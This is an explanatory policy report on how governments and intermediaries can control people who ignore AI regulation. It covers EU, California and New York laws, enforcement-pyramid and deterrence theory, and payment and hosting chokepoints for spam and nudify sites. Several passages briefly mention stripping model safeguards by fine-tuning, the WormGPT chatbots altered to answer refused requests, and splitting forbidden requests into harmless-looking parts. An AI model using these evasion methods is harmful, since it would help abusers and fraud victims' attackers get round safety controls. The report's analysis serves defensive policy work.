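# AI risk controls for actors who ignore regulation

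## Who ignores AI rules, and what those rules assume

Most laws on artificial intelligence place duties on companies. A company that builds or sells an AI system may have to test it for dangers, publish the results, report accidents and label what the system produces. A regulator checks compliance and can fine companies that fall short. This works on firms with an address, a payroll and a bank account. It works much less well on a non-compliant actor, meaning a person or organisation that knowingly does not follow the rules that apply to it, or acts from somewhere those rules are hard to enforce. Examples include a fraudster who uses a chatbot to write to victims, a programmer who removes the safeguards from an AI model and distributes it, and a company that sells an illegal AI service from another country. Governments, banks, web hosts and software firms can act against such people, mostly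 with methods that are older than today's AI and grew out of campaigns against spam, counterfeit goods and computer crime.

### What three AI laws require, and of whom

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the broadest of the current laws. It assigns duties by role, and *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) distinguishes three roles. The first is the provider of a general-purpose model, which can do many different tasks, such as the model behind a chatbot. The second is the provider of a finished system, who often builds on someone else's model. The third is the deployer, the Act's term for whoever uses the system under its own authority, such as a bank that scores loan applicants. The Act applies to anyone who puts a system or model on the EU market, wherever they are based.

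The duties grow with the risk. The European Commission lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and, from December 2026, AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent. Systems for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit and policing will need risk assessments, activity logs, documentation and human oversight. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* dates these duties from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Chatbots must disclose that they are machines, and deepfakes must be labeled. Providers of general-purpose models must share information about them and, if a model is capable enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, assess and reduce that risk.

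*Chapter XII* of the Act sets the fines. The maximum fine for a banned practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For most other breaches, it is €15 million or 3%. The same maximum applies to breaches by providers of general-purpose models, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. For small firms, including start-ups, the lower figure applies, so a start-up with a turnover of €1 million that runs a banned service faces a fine of at most €70,000 under this chapter.

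California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers far fewer people. The text archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier developer as someone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a large frontier developer as one whose corporate group also had revenue above $500 million the previous year. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

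California's Attorney General is the enforcer, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). The California Legislature's analysis of the bill puts the penalty for large frontier developers at up to $1 million per violation. A single maximum penalty would be 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just meets the revenue test. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

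New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is now close to California's law. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the state's Department of Financial Services will have broad power to write and enforce the detailed rules. The amendments adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, so a first violation can now cost a developer $1 million and each later one $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

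These rules all depend on the regulated party taking the first step. In California, a developer's transparency report must give its website and a way for the public to contact it. The developer also files its own incident reports, within 15 days of discovering the incident. A fine set as a share of turnover works only if the company has turnover and an agency or court can collect the money. The EU tries to ensure that regulators have someone to contact by requiring most providers of general-purpose models from outside the EU to appoint a representative there before entering the market, but the provider has to make that appointment itself. If the representative believes the provider is breaking the AI Act, it must end the arrangement and inform the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, which then loses its contact in the EU.

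Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, write that legal enforcement needs "identifiable defendants within a jurisdiction" whom a court can compel to pay or to serve a sentence. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, similarly argues that domestic oversight can hold actors inside a country to account but cannot constrain what people develop elsewhere.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) defends lawmakers' deliberate focus on frontier developers on the grounds that they are few and already visible to the law, while smaller actors are hard for a state even to detect. Governments can also use the most advanced models to see what capabilities many more people, including criminals, will soon have. Ball estimates that a capability that is expensive today costs about a tenth as much within roughly 12 months. If that is even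 approximately right, rules for the largest firms provide only temporary protection, and someone has to use that time to prepare for wider access.

### The supply chain behind an AI service

An AI service depends on several kinds of company. Chip makers design and make the specialised processors. Cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud rent out compute, the processing power those chips supply. A developer uses compute to train a model, which means adjusting an enormous set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish them, and model-sharing sites such as Hugging Face host copies for anyone to download, including versions that other people have altered. A deployer (here in the everyday sense of a firm that offers an AI product to the public) builds a model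 into a website, app or bot, where users type their requests. Curl and Rozenshtein divide the chain into seven stages, which also include the suppliers of training data and the platforms, such as marketplaces and social networks, through which AI output affects the world. One company can fill several of these roles, as Google does.

Some activities along this chain are much easier to detect than others. Koonin argues that an AI programme has no unique observable footprint. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that the largest training runs need thousands of chips in power-hungry data centres, some of which show up in satellite images. A building that draws as much electricity as a town is hard to hide, even if an outsider cannot tell what the chips inside are computing. Koonin's description is accurate for someone altering a downloaded model on a rented machine.

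### Three kinds of non-compliant actor

A criminal user commits an offence with an AI system that somebody else built. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a group had used agents built on its model Claude for cyber-espionage. Agents are programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the culprit was most likely a Chinese state-sponsored group. Such a group fits the category of criminal user only partly, because it breaks the law but has a government behind it and doesn't need to make a profit.

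A rogue developer builds, alters or releases a model in knowing breach of the rules. In June 2025 the security company Cato Networks described two chatbots on sale to hackers as WormGPT. Their makers had adapted existing models, xAI's Grok and Mistral's Mixtral, to answer requests that the originals should refuse. The relevant rules were the suppliers' terms of use and the criminal law on hacking tools, since neither maker came near the thresholds of an AI statute like California's.

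An offshore deployer offers AI to people in one country while its owners, staff and assets are in another. In June 2025, Meta sued Joy Timeline HK Limited, the Hong Kong company behind CrushAI, to stop it from advertising on Meta's platforms. CrushAI is a "nudify" app, which uses AI to make sexual images of real people from ordinary photographs. Meta said it had repeatedly removed the ads and that the company had kept finding ways to place new ones.

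These actors need different things, and their needs determine where anyone can get a grip on them.

| What it takes | Criminal user | Rogue developer | Offshore deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model | An account with an AI service, or a downloaded copy | A model to alter, or the means to train one | Any model that does the job, usually someone else's |
| Compute | Little; the AI service often supplies it | Little for altering a model, a great deal for training a leading one | A steady supply that grows with the number of customers |
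| Hosting | Often none, or something disposable | A place where others can download or use the model | A site, app or bot that stays online |
| Customers | None, only victims | None if the model is free | Many, who must be able to find the service |
| Payment | A way to collect and launder the proceeds | None if the model is free | Regular payments from ordinary people |
| Freedom from arrest | Anonymity, or a country that will not help the police | The same | Owners and assets out of reach of the customers' courts |

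Of the actors who ignore AI rules, the offshore deployer needs the most things to keep operating. If thousands of paying strangers can find its service, so can investigators, payment companies and web hosts. A developer who gives a model away anonymously needs only one successful upload, and has no revenue to cut off afterward.

### Breaking a rule and using a gap in it

Plenty of worrying conduct breaks no AI rule. A company that trains a capable model with slightly less than 10^26 operations has no obligations under California's SB 53. The legislature acknowledged in the law's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risk and may need further legislation. Someone who downloads a finished model and removes its safeguards with a short training run also seems to fall outside the law, because the definition of a frontier developer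 depends on how much computing power the person has used. Ball observes that removing safeguards often takes very little computing power.

Definitions also leave gaps. Under the EU Act, whether a system counts as high-risk depends partly on its intended use, so a provider might hope to avoid the duties by banning use for hiring or credit in its terms of service. Gardhouse and colleagues report that, under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, such a disclaimer alone would not be enough if the provider's other materials show that those uses are feasible and foreseeable.

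Amending the law or publishing guidance can fix a gap in the rules, because firms that respect the law will then change what they do. But amending the law does not stop actors who knowingly break it, and can even make matters worse. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that where a market is easy to enter, rules that bind only established firms may shift activity to less scrupulous ones, and that an unenforceable rule may burden those who comply while giving an illusion of oversight.

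It is largely true that most harmful uses of AI are already illegal. Hacking is still a crime when AI writes the code, and so is fraud when a chatbot writes the message. Curl and Rozenshtein defend existing law on the grounds that people's legal duties stay the same when they use AI. Punishing the user also puts the blame on the person who chose to do harm, without making developers answer for every abuse of a general-purpose product. Legislatures can fill gaps in older statutes, as the US Congress did in 2025 with the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish AI-generated intimate images of people without their consent.

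Existing law prohibits the conduct but is hard to apply. It is enforced only after the harm has occurred. Authorities must identify the user, who can hide behind automated anonymous accounts, foreign servers and encryption. Prosecutors must then prove intent beyond reasonable doubt, perhaps with evidence that only a foreign authority can obtain. The espionage campaign was illegal from its first intrusion, but the law did not prevent it. Existing law also applies mainly to the user, and may not reach the maker of the altered model or the host of the illegal website.

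### Four ways to control someone who does not cooperate

The first is to punish offenders by arresting, fining or suing them, or by seizing their property. The state can do this without their consent, but it must know who they are and be able to detain them or take their assets. Whether the threat of punishment deters people who have already decided to ignore the law is a separate question.

Another way is to deny the offender supplies by putting pressure on an intermediary, a firm whose service the offender needs, such as a bank, web host, domain registrar, app store or cloud provider. The intermediary usually has a licence, a head office and many honest customers, so ordinary regulation works on it even if the offender stays anonymous. Curl and Rozenshtein see compute this way, as infrastructure that governments can control when they cannot control the people who use it. The weakness is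 displacement, the share of blocked activity that moves to another supplier, service, place or method.

Developers can also deny offenders the capability to do the damage. They can train a model to refuse certain requests, watch for suspicious use, check who their customers are, or hold a model back. The EU Act already relies on this method. Its most demanding duties against misuse fall on the providers of the most capable models, who are easy to find, and affect criminals only through those providers. The protection ends when the developer loses control of the model, either because a thief copies the weights or because the developer publishes them as an open-weight model, which anyone can run on their own machines.

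The fourth way is to protect the target instead of restricting the offender. Software firms fix the flaws that an intruder would use, and banks can delay a suspicious transfer long enough to ring the customer. Curl and Rozenshtein call this "armoring the sheep", as opposed to defanging the wolves, a phrase they borrow from the programmer and writer Vitalik Buterin. They recommend it for AI wherever possible, because restricting offenders is difficult and tends to degrade useful technology as well. A repaired flaw stays repaired whatever the attacker's country or model. But the burden falls on the people under attack, and some of them have no such defence. Curl and Rozenshtein give nuclear weapons as the case where restriction is the only option. On a much smaller scale, a teenager whose photographs are already online can do very little to stop a nudify service from using them.

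## Why people break rules, and which penalties reach them

The AI laws now in force rely mainly on fines, which work mostly by deterring people. How well a fine deters people depends on who they are and why they might break the rule. Researchers have sorted offenders by motive for decades, mostly by studying factories, nursing homes and taxpayers. Their categories fit some AI offenders well and others hardly at all, because regulators knew who nearly everyone in those studies was and where to find them.

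### How many people obey, and why others don't

The best-known estimate of how many people obey rules comes from Chester Bowles, who ran the US Office of Price Administration during the Second World War. In the version quoted by regulators from Canada to South Africa, 20% of those subject to a rule will obey it automatically, 5% will try to evade it, and the remaining 75% will obey as long as they think the authorities will catch the 5%. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992), an influential book on enforcement, repeats the figures as a finding about firms.

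In *Revisiting Bowles's Aphorism*, Coglianese (2023) checked Bowles's memoir and found a claim rather different from the aphorism. Bowles was writing about individual motorists under a wartime ban on driving for pleasure, and thought that perhaps 2 or 3% of the public were "inherently dishonest". The percentages did not come from a study. The ban was nearly unenforceable because police could not tell a joyride from a visit to a sick relative, and Bowles concluded that governments should avoid such laws.

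Businesses probably break rules far more often than the 5% suggests. Coglianese cites an estimate by the US Environmental Protection Agency that as many as 75% of major polluters may violate their requirements in a given year, though such counts can include many minor violations, such as late forms. Some companies reportedly made pushing or breaking legal limits part of their business plan; early Uber is the usual example. *The Criminology of Regulation* (Simpson and van Rooij, 2026) describes a review of 33 long-run studies of corporate offending, in which most studies found offending to be common, while a small number of offenders accounted for a disproportionate share of the violations that authorities detected. An AI regulator should expect a similar pattern, with many firms that comply inconsistently and a few that offend persistently, though Bowles's numbers don't show how large either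 group would be.

Why firms break rules matters more than how many do when a regulator chooses a response. Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really responsive regulation*, credit Robert Kagan and John Scholz with dividing offending firms into three types. A calculating firm breaks a rule when doing so is profitable. A principled objector thinks the rule is unreasonable. An incompetent firm would comply if it understood the rule or was better managed. Deterrence suits calculating firms, negotiation suits principled objectors, and education suits incompetent firms. The wrong choice can do harm, because a heavy fine may make an incompetent firm hostile, while education gives a calculating firm more time to break the rule.

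A single offender can have several motives. Baldwin and Black note that later research questioned how distinct the three motives are, and Ayres and Braithwaite give an example from fieldwork in nursing homes. Over three days, John Braithwaite watched one administrator act out of concern for the residents, a liking for power and concern for money.

Valerie Braithwaite's chapter in *Regulatory Theory* (2017) sorts people by their attitude towards an authority, whatever their reason for a particular offence. It lists five "motivational postures". Committed people believe in the authority's mission, while those who capitulate go along with the authority to avoid trouble. People who resist complain that the authority is doing its job badly or unfairly, and fairer treatment can often resolve the complaint. Disengaged people carry on as though the authority did not exist, and game players study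 the rules to get round them. Research links disengagement and game playing to breaking the law. Fair procedure has little effect on people in these two groups, because they have no respect for the authority and expect none in return. Braithwaite therefore argues for credible enforcement with public support.

Much of the evidence comes from Australian tax. *Taxation Threat, Motivational Postures, and Responsive Regulation* (2007) compared 3,253 randomly selected taxpayers with 2,292 who were in conflict with the tax office. Those in conflict felt more oppressed and were more intent on taking control, but they also scored higher on "thinking morally". People who fight the authorities may therefore still care about right and wrong, which is encouraging for a regulator facing an angry open-source developer. The study offers little evidence about fraud gangs, because they don't fill in questionnaires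 from the tax office.

### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite's solution to mixed motives is for the regulator to decide how harshly to treat a firm based on how the firm behaves. They start from Scholz's model of enforcement as a repeated game, in which the regulator and the firm both do better if they cooperate, but each has a reason to cheat. A good strategy in such games is tit for tat, where the regulator goes easy on the firm until it cheats, then punishes it, and forgives it once it complies again.

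The enforcement pyramid adds more steps to this. An inspector first tries to persuade the firm to fix the problem. If persuasion fails, the agency sends a warning letter, then imposes a civil fine, then brings a criminal prosecution. After that, it shuts the plant or suspends the firm's licence. Finally, it revokes the licence. The pyramid narrows towards the top because the agency should settle most cases at the bottom.

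One reason to start gently is that persuasion is cheaper than prosecution. An inspectorate that prosecutes every mine owner will spend more time in court than inspecting mines. Punishment also insults people who were trying to do the right thing, and it encourages whole industries to share methods of resistance. Friendly inspectors also learn more. On the nursing-home inspections John Braithwaite observed in the United States and Australia, a staff member nearly always gave the team a useful tip-off.

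The most severe penalties are meant to make persuasion work at the lower levels of enforcement. Braithwaite's *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* describes a comparison of 96 Australian regulators that identified a group with enormous powers and almost no record of using them. The central bank could take over other banks and seize gold, and oil and gas regulators could stop production on a rig at huge cost. Braithwaite suspects that such powers let an agency rely on gentle persuasion, though the data could not show whether these agencies got better results. Regulators also need intermediate penalties, because a regulator that can only take a television station off the air will hardly ever do so, and the station's owners know that.

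All of this requires a continuing relationship and something for the regulator to take away. Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledge the first limit with the example of a customs offender in a foreign country whom the regulator will meet only once. A profit-seeking offender will cheat every time in that situation, so persuasion fails, but the state can afford to prosecute everyone immediately only for the most serious offences. They also allow for irrational firms, such as nursing-home owners who let the government close them down rather than obey it. Fines do not work on these people, so the state has to incapacitate them, which means removing their ability to offend, usually by revoking a licence.

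Nobody needs a licence to run an anonymous nudify site or upload an altered model, so regulators can't use the top step of the enforcement pyramid, which is revoking a licence. The lower steps fail too, because these people don't reply to a friendly first letter and the regulator doesn't know where to send a fine. Large developers don't need a licence under California's SB 53 either, but persuasion and fines can still work on them because they have investors, customers and staff to worry about.

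Later versions of the theory bring in other parties when the state cannot escalate by itself. Braithwaite developed a pyramid of "networked escalation" because poor countries struggled to regulate powerful corporations alone. Baldwin and Black describe a related three-sided pyramid, designed by Neil Gunningham and Peter Grabosky, in which trade bodies and companies can apply pressure when the government has run out of options. The most promising parties to enlist against an AI offender are its suppliers, at least where they are hard to replace.

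### Offenders the regulator never sees

Baldwin and Black raise practical objections that apply even to licensed firms that regulators can find. Where a breach could be catastrophic, an agency may have to skip the lower steps of the enforcement pyramid. It may also lack the money, evidence or political support to move up to harsher penalties. In English sea fishing, officials issued written warnings only when they had evidence that would probably stand up in court, so even this low step took most of the work of a prosecution. Courts often set fines too low to deter calculating offenders, especially small operators who move around and have no reputation to protect. Many sellers of illegal AI tools are operators of this kind.

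The pyramid also has a fairness problem. Baldwin and Black report Karen Yeung's objection that it matches punishment to a firm's cooperativeness instead of the harm the firm has done. An AI company that causes serious damage but apologises promptly could be punished less than a stubborn hobbyist who causes very little.

Their most serious point for AI concerns detection. The pyramid only tells a regulator how to treat an offender it has found. Fishing boats move about and land their catch at many places around the coast, and inspectors could check only a small fraction of them. The quota system therefore relied on crews to report their own catches, and crews under-reported extensively. Britain's National Audit Office concluded in 2003 that the number of undetected infringements was "impossible to determine". An agency in that position cannot tell whether its methods work, because recorded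 offences could fall if people hid them better, even if just as many people were breaking the rules.

This difficulty is worse for AI regulators. Fisheries inspectors know where the harbours are, but no register lists the people who have downloaded a model and removed its safeguards. California's incident reports, like the catch reports, come from the regulated party. Baldwin and Black recommend that agencies estimate what they are missing, for instance through surveys and random inspections, and change their methods in response. An AI agency could do some of this by regularly searching app stores and model-sharing sites for prohibited services. This would find services that advertise but not private use.

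Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, notes that regulators have found gradual escalation hard to carry out, but suggests that they like the theory partly because it endorses the professional freedom they want. The theory offered scholars a practical way to improve regulation, and it suited a period when governments preferred to keep economic regulation out of politics. Mascini objects that researchers came to treat the pyramid diagram as the whole theory and neglected Ayres and Braithwaite's larger questions about how a society should regulate a capitalist economy.

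Experts also disagree about whether the approach works. John Braithwaite cites a 2016 systematic review of corporate crime deterrence as part of the evidence that it does. Coglianese quotes another review that found "little known about effective strategies" against corporate crime. Sally Simpson was an author of both reviews. The pyramid is still a sensible way to deal with a known developer that may cooperate, but there is no good reason to expect it to work on someone who will never respond to a regulator.

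### When a fine deters

A calculating offender is easier to analyse. Since a 1968 article by Gary Becker, economists have treated an offence as a decision about costs and benefits. In a simple version that allows for offenders who cannot pay, the offender goes ahead if

b > c + p × min(F, A)

Here b is the gain from the offence, c is the cost of operating, p is the chance of having to pay, F is the fine, and A is the value of the assets within the state's reach. The formula uses min(F, A), the smaller of F and A, because a court cannot collect more than the state can reach.

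A hypothetical service earns €1 million, costs €100,000 to run and faces the AI Act's maximum fine of €35 million for a banned practice. It has more than €35 million in assets that a court could seize, and the chance of paying the fine is 1%, so the expected penalty is €350,000. With running costs, the total is €450,000, less than half of what the service earns, so the owner goes ahead. The table shows what happens when one or two of the numbers change.

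| Situation | Operating cost (c) | Chance of paying (p) | Most the state can take | Expected penalty | Total cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | €100,000 | 1% | €35 million | €350,000 | €450,000 | Goes ahead |
| Few assets within reach | €100,000 | 1% | €200,000 | €2,000 | €102,000 | Goes ahead |
| Few assets, but payment is certain | €100,000 | 100% | €200,000 | €200,000 | €300,000 | Goes ahead |
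| Better detection | €100,000 | 5% | €35 million | €1.75 million | €1.85 million | Stops |
| Expensive supplies | €700,000 | 1% | €35 million | €350,000 | €1.05 million | Stops |
| Few assets and very expensive supplies | €1 million | 1% | €200,000 | €2,000 | €1.002 million | Stops |

Raising a fine has no effect once it exceeds the assets a court can seize. If Parliament doubled the fine to €70 million, the owner with €200,000 would still expect to lose €2,000. Even certain punishment would not deter that owner, who could lose everything a court can find and still profit from breaking the rules. An offshore deployer can deliberately keep its money in another country, where the court can't collect the fine.

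The starting case also makes the law look stronger than it is. A start-up with the same earnings would face the AI Act's much lower cap for small firms and could pay the maximum fine from one month's revenue. Confiscating its profits, where other laws permit it, would be a greater threat.

For a company with assets, p does not need to rise far. The owner in the starting case would break even at about 2.6%. p is so small because several steps must all succeed. If a regulator notices one illegal service in five, identifies the owner in one in five of those cases, and wins an enforceable ruling in one in four of the remaining cases, p is 1%. Noticing every service would raise p to 5%, enough to stop this owner even if the later steps did not improve.

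The offender pays the operating cost even if nobody identifies them. A service that has to change web host every week, or pay a middleman to disguise its card payments, bears the expense immediately. Blocking its customers has a similar effect by reducing b. These are the only measures in the table that stop an owner with few assets within reach.

The condition leaves out some important factors. Prison works even on people who own nothing, but the police have to find and detain them first, and arrests for cybercrime are rare. Offenders also act on the risk they perceive, which may be much higher or lower than the actual risk. The gain, b, isn't always financial either. If a developer gives away an unrestricted model out of conviction, or to impress other programmers, b can't be estimated in money.

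### Whether bigger fines or likelier ones work better

In theory, doubling a fine raises the expected penalty as much as doubling the chance of having to pay it, as long as the offender has the assets to pay. Raising the fine seems cheaper, because changing the amount in a statute costs nothing, while catching more offenders means paying more investigators.

Scholz (1997) reports that safety improved at American plants after the Occupational Safety and Health Administration penalized them, but that the size of the penalty made little difference. This contradicts a basic premise of deterrence theory, which attributes compliance to large expected penalties. Scholz also reports that strategies based on deterrence reduced injuries less than cooperative ones. Perhaps even a small penalty makes managers look at a problem they had been ignoring. If so, California's decision to cut the maximum penalty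 in SB 53 may matter less than whether the Attorney General ever brings a case.

That inference is only moderately strong. The managers in those plants had already met an inspector and could expect to meet another. A large AI developer is in much the same position. The findings don't cover people who doubt that any inspector will ever come. For them, the likelihood of detection seems the obvious thing to address first.

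Tax compliance is another reason not to rely on the arithmetic alone. Valerie Braithwaite writes that for Australian taxpayers the odds of detection and the penalties were so low that cheating was rational, yet most people did not cheat. Norms, shame, trust and a sense of identity kept them honest. So the deterrence condition describes the public as a whole poorly, but it probably fits people who run illegal services for profit better, because those with strong scruples have mostly stayed out of that business.

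### Do rules burden only the honest?

A common objection to AI regulation is that criminals ignore the law, so it burdens only people who would have behaved well without it. This is sometimes true. The EU's duty to label deepfakes depends entirely on the cooperation of whoever makes them. An advertising agency will add the label, but a fraudster who clones a voice to ask for money will not. The rule could even help the fraudster a little if the public assumed that recordings without a label were genuine. The objection is stronger still when honest firms lose customers to rivals who ignore the rule.

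The objection fails where the offender depends on somebody who obeys the law. A bank with a legal duty to refuse payments for nudify services will do so whatever the services' owners think of the law. Simpson and van Rooij discuss such third parties under the criminologists' term "capable guardians". Guardians can make an offence more costly or riskier, or alert others who can help. How willing they are depends on the cost and risk to themselves, and on whether they think the job is theirs and within their abilities. Honest firms still carry a burden, as the objection predicts, but now the offender does too. Suppose refusals by banks and hosts add €100,000 a year to the cost of running any illegal service. A service with an annual profit of €60,000 would close, while one with a profit of €900,000 would stay open. Control through suppliers removes the least profitable offenders first, and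 a government should not expect it to remove the most profitable ones without much greater pressure.

People who obey the rules may stop when they see others break them unpunished, so the objection is also wrong to treat the honest and the criminal as fixed groups. Bowles thought that most people wanted to obey but were determined not to be suckers. Ayres and Braithwaite similarly argue that punishing cheats preserves the sense of fairness on which voluntary compliance depends. A company that has spent months testing its image generator may wonder why it bothered if a rival that skipped testing takes its customers and goes unpunished.

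How quickly this happens is uncertain. John Braithwaite accompanied nursing-home inspectors in places that never prosecuted anyone, and found that for-profit homes often agreed to expensive improvements simply because the law required them. Coglianese notes that many Americans followed pandemic restrictions at first and then tired of them, which suggests that compliance can fade for reasons that have little to do with unpunished offenders. Resentment can also spread from one rule to another. Valerie Braithwaite describes Australian students who thought their tuition loans were unjust and retaliated through the tax system by abusing work expenses and not declaring income. AI firms might similarly resent a rule that visibly binds only the well-behaved. That is a reason to enforce or repeal such rules, but not a reason to have no AI rules at all.

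### Which offender is which

Each of the three kinds of AI actor can include every type of offender. The matches below are judgements, because the offender types come from research on ordinary firms and taxpayers.

| Type of offender | Criminal user | Rogue developer | Offshore deployer | Most promising response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating | A fraudster who weighs the takings against the risk of arrest | Someone who sells an altered chatbot to hackers | A nudify company that treats removed ads as a business expense | Better detection and higher operating costs; fines if there are assets to seize |
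| Principled objector | An activist who breaks into systems for a cause | Someone who releases an unrestricted model because they oppose all limits on access | A firm that regards its customers' law as censorship | A fair hearing, which may win over some; for the rest, loss of supplies |
| Incompetent | A person who does not realise that sharing a fake nude is a crime | A hobbyist who has never read the rules | A start-up unaware that a foreign law applies to it | Advice, then a warning |
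| Game player | Someone who splits a forbidden request into harmless-looking parts | A developer who disguises one large training run as several small ones | A service that changes company name and country after each order | Clearer rules and credible enforcement |
| Disengaged | The holder of disposable accounts who ignores every warning | An anonymous uploader who never replies | A company that leaves foreign regulators' letters unopened | Removal of accounts, hosting or payments |

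Incompetent actors do not strictly count as non-compliant, because they do not break the rules knowingly. The table includes them because a regulator often cannot distinguish them from deliberate rule-breakers at first contact. A warning letter is an inexpensive way to find out. A hobbyist who had not heard of the rule will probably take the model down, while a disengaged uploader will do nothing. Where there is an immediate victim, as with a nudify service, the regulator should have the images removed without waiting for a reply.

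State-backed groups, like the one that used Claude for espionage in 2025, fit none of the rows well. Fines do not affect them. Making their operations take more work can still slow them down, because even a large state has only so many skilled operators, but it will not stop them.

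## Finding the supplier an offender cannot easily replace

Pressure on suppliers achieves little if the offender can easily replace what was lost. A website that loses its domain name can buy another within minutes. To find where pressure would be more effective, investigators use value-chain mapping, in which they identify everything an offending business buys and which purchases it would struggle to replace. They look for a chokepoint, meaning something that many offenders need, that few firms supply, and that is slow or costly to replace.

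### How to map an illegal business

An investigator begins by listing everything the business needs, from attracting customers to keeping their money. For an online shop, the list includes advertising, a domain name, a server, a way to take payments and the goods. The investigator then identifies the company behind each item. Public records usually name the registrar, the firm that sold the domain name, but finding the shop's bank generally requires buying something and tracing the payment.

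After identifying the suppliers, the investigator measures how much of the trade depends on each one. Then, as the last step, the investigator estimates how much replacing each supplier would cost and how long it would take. This requires looking at every firm that would take the offender's business, including those that serve no offenders today.

Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011), in *Click Trajectories*, developed this method to study spam. One of their examples began with an email advertising Viagra. Its link led to a domain name registered in Russia nine days earlier. A server in China directed visitors to the shop, which was on a machine in Brazil, and the payment page was in Turkey. A bank in Azerbaijan received the money, and ten days later a package arrived from Chennai, India. Losing any of these suppliers would have interrupted the sale, but most of them had many competitors.

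### The banks behind the spam trade

From August to October 2010, the team collected nearly a billion web links from spam, supplied by anti-spam companies and by spam-sending programs that the researchers ran under observation. Automated browsers visited the sites, and software grouped pages with similar code. The team concentrated on medicines, replica luxury goods and counterfeit software. It found 69,002 domain names selling these goods, but only 45 sales organisations behind them. These organisations supplied the shop designs, took the payments and arranged delivery, while independent spammers brought in customers for a commission of typically 30–50%.

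The researchers then tried to place 120 orders, using a different prepaid Visa card each time. The company that issued the cards shared its records, so the team could see each seller's acquiring bank, the bank that accepts card payments on a merchant's behalf. Of the 120 orders, 76 were authorised and 56 reached final payment. Only 13 banks handled the 76 authorised orders. When the team weighted the results by the amount of spam advertising each shop, three banks handled payment for more than 95% of the goods. Azerigazbank in Azerbaijan alone accounted for over 60%.

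Domain registration looked fairly concentrated too, with almost 40% of the advertised domains at one Russian registrar, NauNet. But there were about 900 accredited registrars, and domain names cost less than $1 each in bulk. Bulletproof hosting, which is web hosting from companies that promise to ignore complaints and police requests, started at about $30 a month. However, the team could not find a payment provider that would open an account for this kind of merchant in less than five days.

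Levchenko and colleagues kept ordering for another four months. Many sellers changed banks during that time, but almost always to another bank the team had already identified. Only one new bank appeared. This is better evidence of scarcity than the 95% figure, because it shows where sellers went when they moved. Savage (2013), who worked on the study, later explained that most of a spammer's resources, with the major exception of banks, cost less to replace than the profit the spammer expects, so closing websites was unlikely ever to work.

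The 95% figure is an estimate based on spam volume, not sales. It also assumes that each sales organisation used the same bank for all its sites, which the test orders supported with two small exceptions. The team left out pornography, the trade in the spam market that most resembles nudify services. They identified a promising target but did not test whether closing merchant accounts would reduce sales.

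### A map of 181 nudify websites

The closest AI counterpart is *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that studies extremism and online abuse. ISD found 181 websites through search engines and social media, and checked by hand that each offered a way to make sexual images. It then used software to collect technical data on all of them, and examined 28 of the busier sites more closely by following their payment pages and reading their terms of service.

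SimilarWeb, a web-traffic company, estimated that the sites had about 40 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026, and that the most popular had over 9 million. It had no data for 21 of the sites. The total probably includes many people who had no interest in undressing anyone, because ISD counted face-swap and image-editing sites that lacked safeguards. ISD's ten busiest sites received about 54 million visits a month. In *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*, Indicator, a publication about digital deception, counted just over 10 million visits to ten leading nudify sites in October 2025. The gap probably reflects the choice of sites more than growth in the trade.

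ISD could establish some links between sites and suppliers much more firmly than others.

| Supply | What ISD detected | What it did not establish |
|---|---|---|
| Content delivery and protection from attack | Cloudflare on 104 sites (58%), Vercel on 28 (16%) | Which company stores the files behind Cloudflare |
| Domain registration | Namecheap for 65 sites (36%) | Who bought most of the names; 80% of sites hide the owner's details |
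| Security certificates | Google Trust Services for 58% of sites, Let's Encrypt for 31% | Who runs the sites; these issuers check identity very little |
| Card payments | References to Square on 39 sites, Stripe on 25, PayPal on 20, Visa on 19 and Mastercard on 14 | Whether any of these sites could take payments through those companies |
| Cryptocurrency | References on 24 sites, including 20 with a wallet address | The full number, because some processors create a new address for each payment |
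| Telegram Stars | Accepted by at least 4 of the 28 sites | How many of the other 153 accept them |

Cloudflare passes a website's pages to visitors through its own network and absorbs floods of hostile traffic. The site's files can be stored on another company's server, so a site that loses Cloudflare may stay online, though it becomes easier to attack and trace.

Other investigations found heavy use of Cloudflare. Indicator's *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* reported that Amazon or Cloudflare served 62 of 85 nudify sites. *Internet Infrastructure Services Empower Deepfake Abuse, New Study Finds* (Cole, 2026) reported on a study that placed Cloudflare, Google and Proton among the dominant suppliers to sites that host abusive deepfakes. But Cloudflare is popular with ordinary websites too, so a high share does not mean nudify sites have no alternative. ISD also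 counted every domain equally, whereas the spam researchers gave more weight to heavily advertised shops, so Cloudflare's share of nudify traffic could be well above or below 58%.

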